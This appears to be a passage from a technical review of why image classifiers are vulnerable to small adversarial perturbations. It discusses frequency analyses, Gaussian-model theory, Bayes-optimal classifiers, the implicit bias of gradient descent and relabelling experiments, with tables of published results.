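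Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the assumption that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency came from studying mainly CIFAR-10. They restricted attacks to single frequencies and tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. High-frequency attacks succeeded most often against standard CIFAR-10 networks, but ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet networks were most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies, even before adversarial training. A second architecture, ℓ2 attacks and resized images gave the same pattern.

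The collections also differ in how much the labels depend on low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet.

These results show that non-robust directions do not always coincide with high frequencies, and the Gaussian model does not require them to. In that model, an ℓ2 attack moves the input along w, which depends on both the class difference and the variance. If the class difference falls with frequency faster than the variance does, the attack concentrates at low frequencies.

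A second experiment by Maiya and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the running example. In the example, robustness lowers clean accuracy almost entirely because the classifier must defend the low-variance feature. Against an adversary who can move only the first feature by 0.5, the best rule's clean error is 0.017%, almost the same as without an adversary. If the adversary can move only the second feature, the clean error is 2.3%. In the experiment, which used ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, training against mostly low-frequency perturbations lowered clean accuracy more than training against mostly high-frequency ones. The loss of accuracy on these datasets must therefore come at least partly from high-variance patterns.

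Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network responds to depend on its architecture and training method as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also attributes the frequencies of perturbations to both the data and the model. For two Gaussian classes, the data alone determine the most accurate rule, so different architectures trained on the same data can differ only in how far, and in what way, they depart from that rule.

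### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Recent work extends these tests to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine them through attention. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial images and recorded which frequencies lowered accuracy. The low and middle frequencies caused most of the accuracy loss in transformers, but not in convolutional networks.

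In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations against a standard ImageNet transformer had less high-frequency content than those against a standard CIFAR-10 network, and more mid-frequency content than those against an adversarially trained transformer. The CIFAR-10 comparison changes both the dataset and the network, so it cannot separate their effects.

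Models that answer questions about images are vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked such models on 400 examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Low-frequency attacks succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency attacks 82%. Because both rates are so high, the test cannot show which frequency band would need the smaller perturbation.

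Robust training may change how a network weights its features more than which features it computes. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a transformer on low- and high-frequency corruptions in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. Its attention changed, but the sparse features they extracted from its internal activity did not change fundamentally. The robust Gaussian rule also keeps the same directions and changes only their weights. The comparison is loose because corruptions such as blurring and sharpening are not worst-case perturbations.

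### Texture instead of a mean shift

Translation invariance explains the low variance of fine patterns, but it also creates a difficulty for the Gaussian account. If the images within each class were exactly translation invariant, every pixel would have the same average colour, and each class mean would be a uniform image. The difference between the means would have no component along any wave, so Fisher's rule could use only overall colour. Real classes are not exactly translation invariant, because objects tend to sit near the centre and skies near the top, but these regularities mostly affect broad patterns. Fur or grass can shift by a pixel without changing the label, so its fine patterns largely cancel in the average.

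Most of the high-frequency information that networks extract is therefore probably texture, meaning the strength and arrangement of fine patterns. Linear features miss this information, which may be why Goh found high-frequency components so weak, whereas Prach and Lampert reached 85% accuracy with convolutional networks.

Low variance also makes texture fragile. Suppose two classes have the same mean and differ only in the coefficients of 1,000 fine patterns, which have standard deviation 0.006 in one class and 0.007 in the other. Linear rules are useless for telling them apart, but the ℓ2 norm of an image's 1,000 coefficients is about 0.19 in the first class and 0.22 in the second, with little variation within a class. A rule that thresholds this norm misclassifies fewer than one image in a thousand. Yet an adversary can move a typical image from one norm to the other with an ℓ2 change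 of only 0.03.

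## Networks that are fooled where the optimal classifier is not

Nobody knows the most accurate classifier for photographs, so when a small change fools a network, the cause could be the data or the way the network learned. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) separated these causes by drawing realistic images from known distributions, for which they could compute the optimal classifier and attack it. Convolutional networks trained on these images were easy to fool even when the optimal classifier was robust.

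### Faces and digits from a known distribution

Richardson and Weiss started with photographs of faces, sorted by an attribute such as smiling or not smiling, and with pairs of handwritten digits. To each class they fitted a mixture of factor analysers, a set of Gaussian clouds that together follow a curved surface. An image from one cloud has the form

x = m + Az + η,

where m is the cloud's centre, z is a short list of standard normal numbers (ten for faces, six for digits), A is a matrix that turns them into a change of the whole image, and η is independent noise in every pixel. Each cloud is therefore wide in a few directions and thin in all the others. The face models had one cloud for every 1,000 photographs.

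Sampling from these models produced 12 datasets of faces and three of digits. The images are slightly blurred but varied and recognisable. Networks trained on the artificial faces were only about five percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real ones. The optimal classifier picks the class that gives an image the higher probability density, and it classified nearly every image correctly.

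### When the optimal classifier is robust

Richardson and Weiss prove that this classifier is robust if the two classes are symmetric and far apart. Symmetric means that every cloud in both classes has the same small noise variance σ², and that the matrices A all have the same singular values. As σ shrinks, the log-density at x comes to depend almost entirely on −r²/(2σ²), where r is the distance from x to the flat surface through the middle of the nearest cloud. The optimal classifier then picks the class with the nearer surface. If surfaces of different classes are at least D apart, no change shorter than D/2 can flip the label, regardless of the number of pixels, because an image lies almost on a surface of its own class and a change of length δ alters each distance by at most δ.

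The classifier is vulnerable if one class varies very little in a direction in which the other varies much more. For example, a single feature might have the same mean in both classes but a standard deviation of 0.01 in one and 0.5 in the other. The densities cross 0.028 from the mean, so a change of that size is enough to make a typical member of the low-variance class more likely under the other class.

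Symmetric data can still be extremely anisotropic, because symmetry between the classes doesn't limit how much the variance differs across directions within each class. The running example, with μ = (2, 0.3) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), is symmetric because both classes have the same covariance. If the variance of its second feature shrank to zero, the two surfaces would be parallel lines 0.6 apart, and the theorem would guarantee robustness only to changes shorter than 0.3. Symmetry therefore protects a classifier only if the class difference across the thin directions is larger than the adversary's budget.

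In the symmetric collection of male and female faces, the distance from an image to the nearest surface of the other class was much larger, averaging 6.2.

### How large a change each classifier withstands

For the symmetric collections, Richardson and Weiss set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 in every cloud. For the asymmetric ones, they added one cloud with a noise level of 0.5 to each class. They let the adversary make changes of any size and recorded the average ℓ2 length at which the decision flipped. On the faces, changes shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 visibly altered the picture.

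Fooling the optimal classifier for male and female faces took an average change of 0.9 on the asymmetric data and 3.3 on the symmetric data. The second figure is close to half of 6.2, as the theorem predicts. The researchers then trained a convolutional network, a linear support vector machine, and a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel on the symmetric data. The RBF machine compares the input with stored training examples and gives nearby ones more weight, so its boundary can curve. The table shows the average change that fooled each classifier.

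| Symmetric collection | Optimal | Convolutional network | Linear machine | RBF machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was easier to fool than the optimal classifier in all 15 collections, although it labelled at least 98% of unaltered images correctly. Adding layers or filters and training on up to a million images brought no significant improvement. A variant of adversarial training made the network robust at only one of the settings tested, and it reduced accuracy considerably there.

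The RBF machine's figures should be read with some caution. Its clean accuracy was as low as 86% in one face collection. The averages also include only successful attacks, and the attack on this machine failed on between 4% and 26% of images. An adversary with no limit on how much it changes an image can always turn one face into another, so the attack must have got stuck on those images, and it may have changed others more than necessary. Still, the result for the network does not depend on the RBF machine, because the optimal classifier is itself accurate and robust.

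A toy problem in the same paper gives the clearest evidence that anisotropy is not the only cause of vulnerability to small changes. Each class consists of a single face photograph plus independent noise of equal variance in all 49,152 pixel values. This is the two-Gaussian model with isotropic covariance, where the optimal classifier's weights point along the mean direction and only a large change can fool it. Small changes still fooled a convolutional network trained on these images.

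On real images, the networks and linear machines were again vulnerable, and the RBF machines were more robust. But on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the RBF machines were on average 7% less accurate than the networks. Real data may therefore involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the symmetric collections were designed not to have.

In the two-Gaussian model, exactly one linear direction gives the lowest clean error, and a learner with enough data has to find it. In the symmetric face collections, the classes hardly overlap, so many classifiers make almost no errors on clean images. The training method, rather than clean accuracy, determines which of them the network learns.

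### Weights that training never changes

Training can pick a fragile classifier when some directions contain no data. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) considers two Gaussian classes in which all but k of the d features are always zero. A linear classifier's weights on the zero features do not affect its clean accuracy, so there are infinitely many optimal classifiers.

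The gradient of the loss for a linear classifier is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it is zero along every empty feature. Gradient descent therefore leaves those weights at their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that, with suitable starting weights, the result has optimal clean accuracy, yet an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of order 1/√(d − k) can fool it on at least 95% of inputs. (The theorem gives the clean error as zero, but the classes overlap, so it should be the lowest possible error.)

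For example, suppose a model has one useful feature, with a mean shift of 2 and a variance of 1, and 10,000 empty features. With unlimited data, minimizing the logistic loss gives the useful feature a weight of 4, so the average score at a class mean is 8. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, their absolute values sum to about 800, and changing every feature by 0.02 can move the score by 16. The clean error is 2.3% and the robust error is 98%. With starting weights a tenth as large, the robust error would be 5.7%.

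Unlike Fisher's discriminant, these networks give weight to directions without a mean shift. Weight decay or adversarial training would remove these leftover weights without reducing clean accuracy.

This can also happen along directions in which the data varies slightly. Gradient descent is slow both to learn along low-variance directions and to remove starting weights along them. With squared error and a variance of 0.0001, 99% of a starting weight remains at training time t = 100. Image collections have many directions with very low variance, so leftover weight could matter for them too, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

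### Clusters that a network averages

The second mechanism does not require empty directions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study data in k round Gaussian clusters, each belonging entirely to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two are about √(2d) apart, which is far enough for a robust classifier to exist.

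Frei and colleagues construct a robust network with a single hidden layer of k ReLU units. Unit j has weights 4c/d, where c is the centre of cluster j, and a bias of −2. Its input is 4 − 2 = 2 at the centre of its own cluster and about −2 near the other clusters, where it is off, so only one unit responds to any given example. The network's output changes at a rate of at most about 4/√d as the example moves, so flipping the label takes a change of order √d.

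Gradient descent finds a different network. Earlier work showed that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training in very small steps takes its weights toward a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of a maximum-margin problem. At such a point, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Frei and colleagues prove that all k clusters contribute comparable amounts to the network as a whole, so the output near any example responds to all k cluster directions at once. An adversary can push along all of them together. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) flips the label of almost every example, even in a wider network.

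A linear rule shows where √(d/k) comes from. Its weight vector is the sum of the centres of the positive clusters minus the sum of the centres of the negative ones, all divided by d. The score at each centre is then 1 or −1, and the weight vector has length √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) from every centre. With a million features and 100 clusters, this distance is 100, while the network with one unit per cluster would tolerate a change of about 500.

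If both classes have equally many clusters, these weights point exactly along the mean direction. The linear classifier is still fragile because averaging many perpendicular centres leaves the two class means only 2√(d/k) apart, and no linear boundary can be further than half that distance from the data on average. A robust classifier therefore has to be nonlinear. The network could represent one, but after training it remains about as fragile as the linear classifier.

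The attack is the same for every example of a class and works on every network that training might produce. Similarly, a single perturbation can fool a real network on many images, and perturbations often transfer between real networks.

Li, Pan and colleagues (*Feature Averaging*, 2024) analyse gradient descent step by step for clusters whose centres are exactly perpendicular. They prove that, from small starting weights, every hidden unit converges to roughly the average of the cluster centres in one class. The proof requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, but the same pattern appeared in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 features.

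More detailed labels can prevent the averaging. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that if each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent learns the centres separately, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order √d. The detailed labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, because a fragile network can fit them just as well.

To test the idea on images, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on the original ten labels, and then used to choose between the two groups, were more robust than networks trained on the two group labels. The result was the same for telling odd digits from even ones. Ten labels are still not enough for real robustness, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are trained on them and fail under standard attacks. If averaging explains these failures, it must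 also happen within classes, for example over the many poses and backgrounds in photographs of dogs.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

The best evidence that the data matter comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial examples. For each training image, they chose a target class, changed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, almost every image in the new collection has the wrong label. They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

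In one version, the targets were random. In the other, the shifted version, every image of a given class received the same new label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The shifted version is the harder test because everything a person can see in the image points to the wrong answer, and a network that learned from it would do worse than guessing. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

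| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

The running example behaves the same way. As an earlier section showed, a classifier trained on inputs perturbed by an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 misclassifies 77% of clean inputs if the perturbed inputs keep their original labels. Giving the perturbed inputs the opposite labels reverses the weights, so the classifier labels 77% of clean inputs correctly. Its weight on the first feature has the wrong sign, but the second feature outweighs it.

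The leftover weights described by Suggala and colleagues would fail this test, because perturbations along empty directions have no counterpart in ordinary data. A network trained on the shifted labels would learn only the wrong association. The experiment therefore rules out empty directions as the sole source of these perturbations.

Success on relabelled images does not rule out the training bias found by Frei and colleagues. In their model, the attack points along the difference between the class means, which is a real property of the data. If the classes have the same number of clusters and the attack is strong enough to flip the labels, averaging the perturbed examples under their new labels recovers the original mean direction. A linear classifier with this direction as its weights classifies ordinary examples correctly. The perturbations therefore pass the test even though a robust,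 accurate classifier exists and training failed to find it. Passing the test shows that perturbations contain information about the classes, but not that an accurate classifier has to be vulnerable.

Ilyas and colleagues made such images using one standard network and shifted labels. They also found that architectures that learned more from these images were more vulnerable to attacks transferred from that network. This supports their view that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

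### Objections to the relabelling experiments

Some of the accuracy could come from robust patterns that the attack strengthens slightly. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them. If the attack moves the feature by 0.1 toward the target class, the feature gains a small correlation of the right sign, which a network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features taken from a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. A linear classifier on these features alone reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the images with random labels, and 6.8% when trained on those with shifted labels.

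So leakage explains part of the 63.3%, perhaps more than Goh's figure suggests, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result.) Leakage does not explain the 43.7% for shifted labels, because there the robust features were misleading and gave an accuracy below random guessing. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they designed the shifted version partly to exclude leakage.

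Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network without transferring to others, and that these could not be used to train a good classifier. They accept that adversarial examples can therefore arise without useful non-robust features. But they claim that such features exist and that standard training uses them, which is enough to make a network vulnerable.

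In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network first learns without labels. They altered CIFAR-10 images to contain mainly the features that either a robust or a standard network uses. They trained networks on the altered images with one supervised method and three self-supervised ones, and fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned representation. The table gives the accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with the original images.

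| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Removing noise from images (diffusion) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Matching altered copies of an image (contrastive) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Filling in hidden patches | 0.90 | 0.31 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

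Under the Gaussian model, the drop in usefulness may show only that these features are hard to find without labels. They would be no less predictive for a network that has labels. In the running example, the second feature predicts the label better than the first but accounts for only 2% of the total variance. A method that learns to reconstruct images without labels can discard a feature that small with little increase in reconstruction error.

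A further result weakens the claim that vulnerability lies in the data alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images to contain mainly features used by a robust network, and reported that standard training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the classifier's accuracy was 15.7% under the usual multi-step attack but only 3.7% under AutoAttack, so removing fragile features from the images was not enough to make the network robust.

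### Whether image classes are far enough apart

In the Gaussian model, accuracy and robustness can conflict because the classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image classes overlap this way by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table shows the smallest such distance in each dataset, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from the last two.

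| Collection | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

By the same argument used above for surfaces, if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on changes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

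They acknowledge that the theorem concerns all possible images of a class, while the measurements cover only those in the collection. The difference is large when there are many features. For example, if two classes have exactly the same distribution, with 3,072 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, no classifier can beat guessing. Yet with 25,000 examples of each, the closest pair from different classes would still differ by about 3.8 standard deviations in some feature, so the sample would look well separated even though the classes overlap completely. Large distances between training images are therefore weak evidence that a robust, accurate classifier exists.

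Human vision is better evidence because, as Suggala and colleagues point out, people recognise images accurately and are not confused by small changes. They prove that adversarial training need not reduce clean accuracy if no change within the budget alters the optimal rule's answer on any input. This holds even when labels are noisy. In their example, inputs fill two squares with sides of length 2 and a gap of 2 between them, and 30% of the labels in each square are wrong. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of up to 1 does not reduce clean accuracy there. Gaussian classes never satisfy the condition for this result, since some inputs always lie close to the boundary.

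If photographs do satisfy this condition, the conflict in the running example does not hold for every classifier of photographs. It could still hold for the classifiers that networks learn in practice, if those depend mostly on fragile patterns and cannot replace them with the patterns people see.

The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty comes from learning from limited data. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. The robust Gaussian classifier for a known distribution has no such gap between old and new data.

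Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed these gaps. On images of house numbers, it raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the network without dropout had not reached the best possible compromise between them.
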